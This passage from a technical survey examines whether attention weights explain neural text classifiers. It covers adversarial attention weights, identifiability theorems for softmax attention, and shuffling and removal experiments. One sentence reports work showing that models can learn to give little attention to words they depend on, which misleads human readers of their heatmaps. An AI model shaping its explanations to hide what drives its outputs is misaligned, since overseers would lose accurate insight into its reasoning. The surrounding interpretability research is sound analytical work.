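On Anemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of the texts are positive and that positive texts tend to contain a few indicative tokens, which makes the original weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original ones, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

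These are different adversaries from the ones in the earlier table, and all of them used $\lambda = 0.001$, which allowed larger differences in attention. On Diabetes, the adversary reached an F1 score of only 0.690, so its weights came from a weaker classifier. The IMDB result needs another explanation, because the adversary scored 0.905 but the network using its weights scored only 0.700.

### Do the adversary's weights misdescribe the adversary?

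The IMDB result does not show that the adversary's heatmap is a false account of its predictions, because the control does not involve the adversary's own computation. The small network's score depends only on the texts, their labels and the imposed weights. It would still score 0.905 on IMDB with the original LSTM's weights if someone presented those weights as an explanation of the adversary, even though the adversary did not use them.

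An adversary can use context that the small network lacks. Suppose it gives "film" a weight of 0.9 in "a dull film". Its LSTM has already processed "dull" by the time it reaches "film", so the hidden state there can carry the negative judgement. The small network has only a fixed vector for "film", which doesn't help it tell a good review from a bad one. The weights can therefore be useless to the small network even though they correctly show which hidden state dominated the adversary's average.

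Measurements of ordinary LSTMs show that context spreads across hidden states. *Staying True to Your Word* computed the prediction each hidden state would give if it received all the attention weight. In one SST example, most tokens, including words that express no sentiment, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. An adversary trained on such texts can therefore attend to many different positions and still make nearly the same prediction.

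For more direct evidence about the adversaries, Wen and colleagues ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight. They then pooled the states at each rank across all texts and estimated their mutual information with the model's output, which measures how informative the states are about it. For ordinary LSTMs with additive attention, the rankings by weight and by mutual information had an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower for the adversaries, so their largest weights still tended to go to the hidden states that were most informative about their own outputs.

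Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic, because a hidden state with a larger weight contributes more to the output. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they related the output to hidden states, not to the input words. Their result suggests that the adversaries' weights describe the last step of the computation reasonably well, but it does not show which words influenced the hidden states.

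Good performance in the control would not establish faithfulness either. The LSTM sees the whole text when it computes its weights, so the weights can reveal the class. If a model always attended to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, the small network could classify the reviews perfectly from these two words. This may partly explain why the original LSTM's weights worked better than those the network learned without context.

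Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The control uses correct labels, so weights score well if they help to solve the task, whether or not they reflect what a particular model did. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves call the interpretation the control supports "model-agnostic".

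The control does show that the original and adversarial heatmaps are not interchangeable for a reader who takes the highlighted words at face value. On IMDB, the words that the original model weighted heavily are individually much better evidence of a review's sentiment than those that the adversarial model weighted heavily. To find out whether either heatmap identifies the words its model depended on, an investigator would have to change that model's input words or hidden states and observe its prediction.

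*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* found that models can learn to assign little attention to words their predictions depend on, and that this misled human readers.

### Questions and pairs of sentences

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only binary classification of single texts. Wen and colleagues tried to extend the adversary to question answering on bAbI and to inference between sentences on SNLI, but report that the method did not produce different attention weights. They give no figures for these attempts and do not say which values of $\lambda$ they tried.

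This failure is consistent with the results of shuffling the weights. The question or second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights, so an adversary has to move the weights to other tokens while keeping them dependent on that text. A sentiment classifier, by contrast, can attend to almost any position that carries the overall judgement. Other positions may still suffice for some questions. In one bAbI story, for example, the per-input search found a second occurrence of the answer. But a trained adversary would need a rule for finding such positions in every story, and many stories may not contain any.

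## What a model's behaviour on all inputs says about its attention

A trained adversary matches another model's predictions only approximately, and on a limited set of texts. Two models that gave exactly the same output on every possible input could differ much less in their attention weights. On one text, many different sets of attention weights can produce the same output because of the null space. But a model computes the weights for all texts from the same parameters, so its outputs on other texts can rule out the alternatives.

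In the review "brilliant funny film", the words have polarity scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the review's score is 2.8. Attention weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.41, 0.58, 0.01) would both give this result. If the classifier computes each word's attention score and value vector from that word alone, an observer can tell which of the two sets of weights it used by running it on "brilliant film". Removing "funny" does not change the ratio between the other two weights, because the softmax divides every exponential by the same sum. The weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of 3, whereas (0.41, 0.58, 0.01) become 0.98 and 0.02, which gives 3.9.

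### What no observer can recover

Some differences between models never affect their outputs, such as changes to a head's queries and keys that preserve its score matrix. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(W^Q G)\,(W^K G^{-\top})^\top = W^Q (W^K)^\top,$$

so an observer cannot distinguish the original queries and keys from the transformed ones. Doubling every query and halving every key is a simple case. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that if the rank of the score matrix equals the key length, only such transformations produce the same score matrix from different queries and keys. In a BERT-base head, whose keys have length 64, $G$ contains 64² = 4,096 free numbers.

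Because the score matrix stays the same, this symmetry doesn't change the attention weights on any text, so it produces no alternative heatmaps. An observer therefore loses nothing by trying to recover the score matrix instead of the queries and keys.

The symmetry is smaller in many current language models, which encode word order by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on its position. These rotations come between the query and key matrices, so $G$ cancels only if it commutes with all of them. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that $G$ can then only apply one scaling and one rotation to each pair of components. For keys of length 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

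*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes two more symmetries of multi-head attention. An invertible matrix can transform a head's value vectors if the output matrix reverses the change, and the heads can be reordered. Neither changes the set of heatmaps, although reordering changes which head each heatmap belongs to.

In a stack of attention layers with nothing between them, a layer can also express its output in different coordinates if the next layer reverses the change. The second layer's own score matrix $A_2$ is then not unique, but its scores are. If $V_1$ is the first layer's value matrix, these scores depend on $A_2$ only through

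$$M_2 = V_1 A_2 V_1^\top,$$

which is the second layer's score matrix in the coordinates of the original input. The matrices $M_3$, $M_4$ and so on are defined in the same way, using the product of all earlier value matrices. Multiplying the value matrices of all layers gives the combined value map $L$. Together, $L$ and the score matrices $M_i$ determine the output and every layer's attention weights on every input.

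### From one layer to many

With one layer and one head, an observer can recover both $L$ and the score matrix $M$ from inputs of two tokens. If both tokens have the same vector $x$, their average is $x$ whatever the weights are, so the output is $xL$. Trying different vectors reveals $L$. If the tokens have different vectors $x$ and $y$, the output at the position of $x$ lies between $xL$ and $yL$, and its location reveals the weight $\alpha$ on $x$, provided $xL$ and $yL$ differ. The softmax then gives

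$$\ln \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = x M (x-y)^\top.$$

Each input of this kind supplies one linear equation for the entries of $M$, and enough of them determine it.

Henry and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single softmax layer's behaviour on all inputs determines $L$ and $M$, unless its output is always zero. This result depends on normalizing the weights. Their paper mainly studies "lightning" attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, so doubling the scores and halving the value vectors leaves the output unchanged.

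A second layer makes recovery harder because the observer can no longer choose that layer's input vectors. Henry and colleagues conjectured that, for almost all parameters, the input-output function of a deep softmax network still determines $L$ and every $M_i$. They tested this on networks with two layers, three tokens and widths from 3 to 10. Using 250 random inputs, they counted the independent directions in which a small parameter change affects the outputs, and the count matched the conjecture at every width. This test can only detect alternatives close to the original parameters, so it could not exclude more distant ones. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still described the question as open.

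*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) gives a proof that covers softmax. The theorem applies to a network of known depth with one head per layer, in which every token can attend to every other. It requires that $L$ is not zero and that, in every layer, $xM_ix^\top$ is nonzero for some vector $x$. With softmax, the last layer is exempt from the second condition. Random parameters would almost never violate these conditions.

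Under these conditions, no other choice of $L$ and $M_1, \dots, M_D$, where $D$ is the number of layers, gives the same function, even if that choice violates the conditions. So if two such networks have the same output on every input, they also have the same attention weights in every layer on every input. This holds even if $L$ reduces each token to a single number. The proof is so recent that few other researchers can have checked it.

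### How small differences reveal the scores

Konda's proof begins with inputs whose tokens all equal the same vector $m$. Any weighted average of copies of $m$ is $m$, so each layer's averaging leaves the tokens unchanged and the output is $mL$. As in the one-layer case, this determines $L$.

To learn about the scores, the observer makes the tokens slightly different. Suppose there are two tokens, $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Leaving aside the value map, a softmax layer with score matrix $M$ turns them into

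$$y_{\pm} = m + \varepsilon z \tanh\!\left(\varepsilon\, m M z^\top \pm \varepsilon^2\, z M z^\top\right).$$

The mean of the two tokens moves by about $\varepsilon^2 (m M z^\top) z$, and half the difference between them shrinks from $\varepsilon z$ to about $\varepsilon^3 (z M z^\top) z$. The next layer therefore receives two tokens much closer together and moves their mean much less.

Suppose $m$, $z$ and all the score matrices are the number 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The tokens start at 1.1 and 0.9. The first layer turns them into about 1.0110 and 1.0090, which moves their mean by 0.01. The second layer moves the mean by about one millionth, and the third by about $10^{-18}$.

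In general, the effect of the first layer on the mean begins with a term in $\varepsilon^2$, that of the second with $\varepsilon^6$ and that of the third with $\varepsilon^{18}$. This lets the observer recover the layers one at a time:

1. The $\varepsilon^2$ term in the mean output comes only from the first layer. Measuring it for many choices of $m$ and $z$ gives $M_1$.
2. The observer now knows exactly what the first layer does and can subtract its whole effect on the mean, including all higher powers of $\varepsilon$.
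3. The remainder begins at $\varepsilon^6$, and its leading term comes only from the second layer. It contains a known factor, $(z M_1 z^\top)^2$. Dividing by this factor gives $M_2$.
4. The same steps give $M_3$ from the $\varepsilon^{18}$ term, and so on.

The division explains the condition on the score matrices. If $z M_1 z^\top$ were zero for every $z$, the two tokens would leave the first layer with the same vector, and this method would reveal nothing about later layers.

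### When a layer makes all tokens equal

A layer whose score matrix is zero gives every token the same weight, so all its outputs are the same vector. No later layer can separate them, so the later layers' score matrices can be anything without changing the function. Konda points out that we couldn't tell whether a given one of these matrices is zero, even with unlimited inputs and perfect precision.

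With three or more tokens, this happens in a softmax layer only if its score matrix is zero. With two tokens, it also happens whenever the matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Konda classifies all such cases for two-layer softmax networks. For deeper networks with at least three tokens, the classification is still incomplete when antisymmetric score matrices occur alongside others.

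When all the tokens in a layer are identical, each one gives the same score to all of them, so the softmax returns equal weights whatever the score matrix is. The heatmaps are therefore still determined even when the later score matrices are not. If $L$ is zero, however, the output is always zero and any score matrices fit, so the heatmaps are undetermined too.

### Exact recovery needs extreme precision

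The proof assumes that the observer can measure arbitrarily small effects. Konda quantifies the difficulty using the function's Taylor series, its expansion in powers of the input around zero. To identify a softmax network's parameters locally from this series, an observer needs terms up to degree 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four. Lower-degree terms do not depend on the last layer's score matrix.

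These degrees follow from the shrinking differences between the tokens. In the first layer, the change in the mean, $(m M z^\top) z$, contains one factor of $m$ and two of $z$, so its degree is 3. The difference between the tokens has degree 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. In each later layer, the change in the mean contains one factor of $m$ and two of the difference left by the previous layer, so its degree is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 in the second layer, 19 in the third and 55 in the fourth. For $D$ layers the degree is $2 \cdot 3^{D-1} + 1$, which is 354,295 for twelve layers.

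Small queries and keys make recovery even harder. If they shrink in proportion to a number $t$, the effect of small changes to them shrinks in proportion to $t$ in the first layer, $t^5$ in the second and $t^{17}$ in the third. Konda tested this on a three-layer network with 96 parameters. Because of symmetries, the parameters can change in 44 independent directions without affecting any output, which leaves 52 directions that do affect the output. At small values of $t$, a calculation in standard double precision that ignored effects below one ten-billionth of the largest found only 40 of the 52. The missing 12 belonged to the last layer, and a calculation with 120 digits found them. Someone who relied on the double-precision result might mistake the last layer's very small effect for evidence that its attention was unidentifiable.

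Noise can also make recovery inaccurate, even when almost everything else is known. Konda tried to recover a single unknown number in the final layer from one noisy output. Noise with a standard deviation of about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ caused a typical error of 0.5 percent, and noise a thousand times larger caused an error of 131 percent.

### Several heads in one layer

A multi-head layer outputs the sum of its heads' contributions, so an observer doesn't see any head on its own. The heads are still identifiable from the layer's outputs on all inputs if their score matrices are distinct and their parameter matrices have full rank. Under these conditions, two layers that always give the same output have the same number of heads and the same score matrices, though possibly in a different order. Tran and colleagues extend this result to heads with rotary position encoding.

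Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, consider an observer who sees only one number, computed at the final token. They allow heads to share a score matrix. Such heads always have the same attention weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their value maps. The observer cannot distinguish contributions of 3 and 1 from contributions of 2 and 2. Kim and Kim therefore merge heads that have equal score matrices and discard any merged head whose value maps cancel. They prove that the outputs on all three-token inputs determine the remaining merged heads. The observer can therefore recover every heatmap except those of heads whose contributions cancel on every input.

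Their method for separating the heads uses inputs made of one odd token, $q + u$, followed by $n$ copies of another token, $q$. Let $r_h$ be the exponential of the difference between the scores that head $h$ gives to the odd token and to a copy. The head's weight on the odd token is then $r_h / (n + r_h)$. Compared with the output for $q$ alone, the output changes by

$$\sum_{h} c_h \frac{r_h}{n + r_h},$$

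where $c_h$ is the change that head $h$ would cause if it put all its weight on the odd token. A head with $r_h = 1$ gives the odd token half the weight when there is one copy and a tenth when there are nine, whereas a head with $r_h = 9$ gives it 0.9 and 0.5. Because the heads' contributions fall at different rates as $n$ grows, $2H$ such measurements are enough to separate $H$ heads. Inputs built from sums of the chosen vectors then show which results belong to the same head.

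For a model with 8 heads and token vectors of length 128, the method recovers 132,096 parameters from 524,273 inputs. It succeeded on all 100 test models of this size when the outputs had 180 digits. When Kim and Kim rounded the outputs to double precision, the method often failed even on models with token vectors of length 3. It succeeded on 99 of 100 such models with two heads, 1 of 100 with four and none with eight.

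*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that nothing later in a transformer can recover a head's contribution from the summed output. This is true of a single sum if the observer knows nothing else, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. But Cirrincione's formal theorem, which rules out recovery by any linear map, is too strong. In BERT-base, the outputs of the 12 heads, each of length 64, together match the model's width of 768, and Cirrincione concedes that the map from all the head outputs to their sum is then generally invertible. Anyone who knows the output matrix can invert it and calculate each head's contribution. The proof assumes that different outputs of a head can lead to the same contribution, which cannot happen if the head's share of the output matrix has full rank.

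It is possible to tell which parts of a single sum come from which heads, but only with further information, such as the output matrix. Kim and Kim's observer does not know the output matrix, but can separate the heads by watching how the sum changes from input to input.

### Which solution training selects

The uniqueness theorems assume that any vector can appear at any position. Real texts are more restricted, and models with different heatmaps can give exactly the same outputs on them. Suppose a prediction depends on $x_1 A + x_2 B$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent the two previous words and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. One head could attend to the first word and apply $A$, while another attends to the second word and applies $B$. Alternatively, one head could weight both words equally and apply $2B$, while another attends only to the first word and applies $A - B$. Both solutions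 give the same sum for every pair of words. The heads attend by position alone, and an observer who can change the words but not the position information cannot tell the two solutions apart.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied which solution training finds for a task of this kind. They generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four that influence it to different degrees. They trained transformers with one attention layer and three heads to predict the next token. Many combinations of heatmaps and value matrices would solve the task, but training consistently led to the sparse solution in which each head attends to its own group.

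All three heads first attended to the most influential group. One then moved to the second group, and eventually another to the third. With too little training data, the model did not complete all the stages. A simplified version of the model learned only the first group when Yüksel and colleagues started its heads with identical attention parameters, because nothing made the heads diverge.

Training can therefore favour one heatmap even when the model's behaviour is consistent with several. This tendency comes from the training process and was observed here on synthetic sequences. However, when the groups overlapped, several sparse solutions could exist, and the starting parameters could influence which one the model learned.

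### From these models to language models

None of the uniqueness theorems covers the combination of components in a typical language model. Such a model has many layers with several heads each, a causal mask that hides later tokens, residual connections, and MLP layers, which are small networks that transform each token's vector separately.

| Theorem | Layers | Heads per layer | Causal mask | MLP layers | Residual connections |
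|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Konda | Any number | 1 | No | No | No |
| Tran and colleagues | 1 | Several | No | No | No |
| Kim and Kim | 1 | Several | Makes no difference | One, in an extension | No |

A mask makes no difference to Kim and Kim's result because they observe only the final token, which can attend to all the others with or without one. Their extension adds an MLP layer with no constant terms and with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Reversing the sign of every input vector reverses the sign of the attention output but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a$, subtracting the two final outputs cancels the nonlinearity. This method would not generally work with constant terms or other activation functions.

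The query-key symmetry also holds in real models, though only in its smaller form if they use rotary encoding. Residual connections restrict how coordinates can change between layers. Each layer adds its output to vectors that later layers also read, so such a change must apply to the whole model at once.

Konda's proof does not carry over directly to models with residual connections or causal masks. It separates the layers by the powers of $\varepsilon$ at which their effects begin, which works only because each layer drastically shrinks the differences between tokens. A residual connection adds the original vectors back, so the differences generally remain proportional to $\varepsilon$. They also do so under a causal mask. With two nearly equal tokens, the first can attend only to itself and the second moves about halfway towards it, so the distance between them roughly halves. In both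 cases, every layer's scores begin to affect the output at $\varepsilon^2$. Later layers should be much easier to detect than in Konda's model, but an observer can no longer isolate them one by one, so a proof would need another method.

Henry and colleagues expect uniqueness to hold in lightning attention with residual connections, but have not proved it. In June 2026, Tran and colleagues knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Konda's theorem has since given one for the simplified networks it covers, but not for models with several heads or MLP layers.

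Also, observers of a language model can usually enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas Konda's proof needs vectors that are arbitrarily close together. For a single head without position information, the two-token equations still determine the score matrix if the vocabulary's token vectors are varied enough. With several layers, agreement on every possible text is a weaker condition than agreement on every possible vector, and no theorem here shows that it determines the attention weights.

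## When changing the weights changes the prediction

We can infer a model's attention weights from its outputs on many texts only if the weights affect those outputs. The effect of changing the weights on a single text ranges from almost nothing, as in many film reviews, to a different answer, as in much question answering. Researchers studied the reasons for this variation mainly between 2019 and 2022, using recurrent classifiers and early transformers such as BERT. These models were small, but the arithmetic behind the results applies to any weighted average.

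In a two-class classifier with one attention layer, a text's score is the weighted average of its tokens' polarity scores $p_t$. If each weight changes by $\delta_t$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s = \sum_t \delta_t \, p_t = \sum_t \delta_t \, (p_t - c)$$

for any constant $c$, because the changes in the weights sum to zero. Only the differences between polarity scores matter. Moving a share $D$ of the weight from some tokens to others changes the score by at most $D$ times the gap between the highest and lowest polarity scores. In "brilliant funny film", with polarity scores of 4, 2 and 0, moving 0.4 of the weight changes the score by at most 1.6.

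If the gap is narrow, no change in the weights can affect the prediction much. If the gap is wide, many changes have a large effect, but in a text of three or more tokens some still have none. In this review, for example, going from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) leaves the prediction the same. A model can therefore be sensitive to random changes in its weights even when very different weights would give the same prediction.

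### Mixing in the encoder

Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came from the recurrent encoder, whose hidden states can each reflect every word in the text. Suppose an encoder moves the polarity scores in "brilliant funny film" halfway towards their average, from 4, 2 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1. Any change in the weights then has half as much effect on the score, and the median change in probability from shuffling the weights falls from about 0.06 to 0.04. If the encoder mixed the words completely, all three polarity scores would be 2 and every set of weights would give the same prediction.

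Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights reflect the influence of individual words by comparing them with two other measures. The first was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The second was how much the prediction changed when they deleted each word in turn and reran the model.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 percent of the pairs. The table gives mean values for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differ.

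| Dataset | Weights and gradients, bidirectional LSTM | Weights and gradients, averaging encoder | Weights and word removal, bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
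| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately. Across all datasets, the mean correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 for this encoder and from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM.

Part of this difference follows from how the gradients are computed. With the averaging encoder, a word can affect the output only through its own hidden state, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. With the LSTM, a word's gradient is the sum of its effects through every hidden state it has influenced. The results therefore support the idea that mixing weakens the link between weights and words, but they do not show that a model without mixing has only one suitable heatmap.

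Kendall's tau may also exaggerate the disagreement, because the order of two irrelevant words counts as much as the order of two important ones. Mohankumar and colleagues used the Pearson correlation instead, which depends more on the few largest weights. For an ordinary LSTM, they found average correlations with gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Their models differed from Jain and Wallace's, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. Still, the words with the largest attention weights may match the gradients better than the low tau values suggest.

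Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but doubted that noise from irrelevant words was the whole explanation. Such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and word removal, yet these two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by an average of more than 0.2 in tau.

### Removing the most attended positions

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the attention layer separately from the encoder by removing hidden states instead of words. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and recomputed the prediction. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on five- or ten-class scales.

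In one test, Serrano and Smith used a recurrent model that attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They removed either the largest sentence weight or another sentence weight chosen at random, and left the word weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of test texts whose predicted class changed.

| Dataset | Only when removing the largest weight | Only when removing the random weight | In both cases | In neither case |
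|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The largest attention weight clearly mattered more than a random one, but removing it left the predicted class unchanged for 86 to 91 percent of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

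The two-class classifier helps to explain it. If the text's score is $s$, removing token $t$ changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(s - p_t).$$

The effect of removing a token depends on its weight and on how far its polarity score is from the text's score. "Funny" and "film" both have a weight of 0.2, but removing "funny" raises the text's score from 2.8 to 3.0, while removing "film" raises it to 3.5. Removing a token with a weight of 0.9 would have no effect if its polarity score equalled the text's score.

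For new weights to change the predicted class, at least two hidden states must also lead to different classes on their own. Serrano and Smith's output layer is linear, so if every hidden state on its own would lead to the class "Sports", every weighted average of them would too. They suggest that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

In a second test, Serrano and Smith removed hidden states one at a time until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders of removal: by attention weight from largest to smallest, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by this gradient multiplied by the weight. If a ranking identifies the states the decision depends on, removing the top few should change the class.

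The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order, but often many more than the gradient order. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further. This fits the formula, in which the weight is only one of two factors.

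Some of the recurrent models had a single attention layer over all the words in a text, usually hundreds. In these models, the class often changed only after Serrano and Smith had removed a large fraction of the positions. Until then, the remaining weights are an alternative set that preserves the class, though not necessarily its probability. If the removed positions held 90 percent of the original weight, the JSD between the original and the remaining weights is 0.53. The results exclude texts whose class never changed, even when Serrano and Smith replaced the attention layer's output with zeros.

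When Serrano and Smith then replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, which combines each word only with its nearest neighbours, the predicted class changed much sooner. It changed sooner still with no encoder. The datasets and the form of attention stayed the same, so this is good evidence that recurrent encoders spread the information needed for a decision over many positions.

In models without an encoder, ranking positions by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. But these models were less accurate than the recurrent versions, scoring 72.3 percent instead of 75.5 percent on Yahoo Answers and 50.2 percent instead of 56.6 percent on Amazon.

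### Single texts and pairs of texts

Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights did little harm to models that classify single texts but severely hurt the performance of models that relate one text to another. They also tested equal weights, either using them throughout training or substituting them for the learned weights in a trained model. The table gives a quality score for translation and percent accuracy for the other tasks.

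| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout training | Equal weights only after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| English-German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The small losses on IMDB and Yelp in the middle column agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter's control with equal weights. On SNLI, training could not make up for the loss of attention, which was the output layer's only source of information about the second sentence. Without access to the question, the CNN model still found the missing name about a third of the time, perhaps because some names in an article are likely answers to any question about it.

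Pairing texts also forces the hidden states to differ from one another. In the bAbI model, a story has the same hidden states whatever the question is. If the answer to one question is "garden" and the answer to another is "kitchen", the model must produce both answers from these states by changing only the weights. A sentiment classifier needs to produce only one label for each text, so every hidden state can encode the same label. In pair tasks, therefore, the weights cannot all give the same prediction, though some alternative weights can still do so.

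Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast differently. They argue that attention over a single text acts as a gate, which scales each hidden state up or down, and that the attention weights therefore do not reflect the model's reasoning. This doesn't follow, because closing the gate on an important hidden state can change the prediction. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones in the trained IMDB and Yelp models also lowered their accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, so these models did depend on their learned weights to some extent.

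They also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews with shuffled weights, the annotators said yes in only 12 percent of cases, yet 84 percent of the predictions were correct. For bAbI stories with shuffled weights, only 24 percent of the predictions were correct. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore weaker evidence of a correct prediction in sentiment classification than in question answering.

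Transformers behaved differently from the recurrent classifiers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in one layer of BERT after another, its performance fell substantially even on single texts. They argue that this happened because each weight in a transformer depends on a pair of tokens, so the gate argument does not apply.

The position of attention within the model probably matters too. In the recurrent classifier, shuffling affects only the last step, after the encoder has run. In a transformer, shuffling the weights in an early layer disrupts the inputs to all later layers, and therefore their value vectors. This sensitivity to random shuffles is compatible with the null-space theorem, which guarantees only that certain carefully chosen changes have no effect.

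### Similar hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues had attributed the weak effect of shuffling to similar hidden states, so they tried two ways of making the states differ. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM leaves the network's design unchanged but adds a penalty to the training loss for high conicity, their measure of similarity.

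On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5 to 88.5 percent. Accuracy fell more on CNN, from 63.1 to 58.2 percent. Removing the most attended hidden states changed the predicted class sooner than before. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews dropped from 28.6 to 3.1 percent. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose on every dataset except SNLI, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

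Some of this improvement may come from using less context. On SST, the Diversity LSTM's accuracy was 79.95 percent, compared with 80.05 percent for a network that processes each word separately and 81.8 percent for an ordinary LSTM. The Diversity LSTM can still use context when a task requires it, however. On bAbI questions with one supporting fact, it answered every question correctly, while the network without context answered 42 percent correctly.

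Conicity is also an imperfect guide to how much the weights matter, because it measures angles from the origin, whereas the effect of the weights depends on differences between the hidden states. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a conicity of 0.995, but if $\theta$ is (0, 4), their polarity scores are 4 and −4, so moving weight between them can reverse the prediction. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if $\theta$ is (2, 2), both have a polarity score of 2 and moving weight between them has no effect.

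Making the hidden states less similar can increase the number of linearly independent states, which can make the weights on a short text more identifiable from the attention layer's output. But it cannot make the weights identifiable from a two-class prediction on a text of three or more tokens. Mohankumar and colleagues tested random shuffles and removals but did not report a search for alternative weights. Their results show that a typical change has more effect, but very different weights may still give the same prediction.

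Annotators also compared heatmaps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72 percent of the Yelp reviews and 99 percent of the bAbI stories, which shows that its heatmaps were more plausible.

### Long and short value vectors

A heatmap shows each token's weight but not the length of the value vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared the weights with these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences averaging 122 tokens. They measured the value vectors after applying each head's share of the output matrix.

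For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. A word's rarity was strongly related to the length of its vector, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but almost unrelated to its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through the length of their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show. In a translation transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered more accurate word alignments from the lengths of the weighted vectors than from the weights alone.

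It is tempting to conclude that the separator's weight can change freely because its vector is short. But the weights have to sum to one, so any weight taken from the separator must go to other tokens. Moving an amount $w$ from the separator to token $j$ changes the head's output by

$$w\,(v_j - v_{\text{sep}}).$$

Moving weight $w$ from a token with a short vector to token $j$ barely changes the output if token $j$ is a full stop with a similarly short vector. If token $j$ has a long vector, the output changes by roughly $w$ times that vector's length. Moving weight among tokens with short vectors therefore has little effect, but moving it to tokens with long vectors has little effect only if those vectors nearly cancel out.

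Length also depends on a learned constant included in the vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. This constant adds the same amount to the output whatever the weights are, so changing it would change the vectors' lengths but not the effect of moving weight between them. Lengths are useful for estimating how much each token contributes to the output, but distances between vectors are a better guide to whether alternative weights exist.

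### Training for stable or informative weights

Several researchers tried to make attention a better explanation by changing how models learn. Some of their methods make predictions more sensitive to the attention weights, while others make predictions less sensitive to them.

*Staying True to Your Word* argues for sensitivity. If a decision changes easily when the weights change, fewer sets of weights are compatible with it. The paper proposes four ways to keep each hidden state close to its own word:

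- attaching the word vector to the hidden state
- adding the word vector to the hidden state
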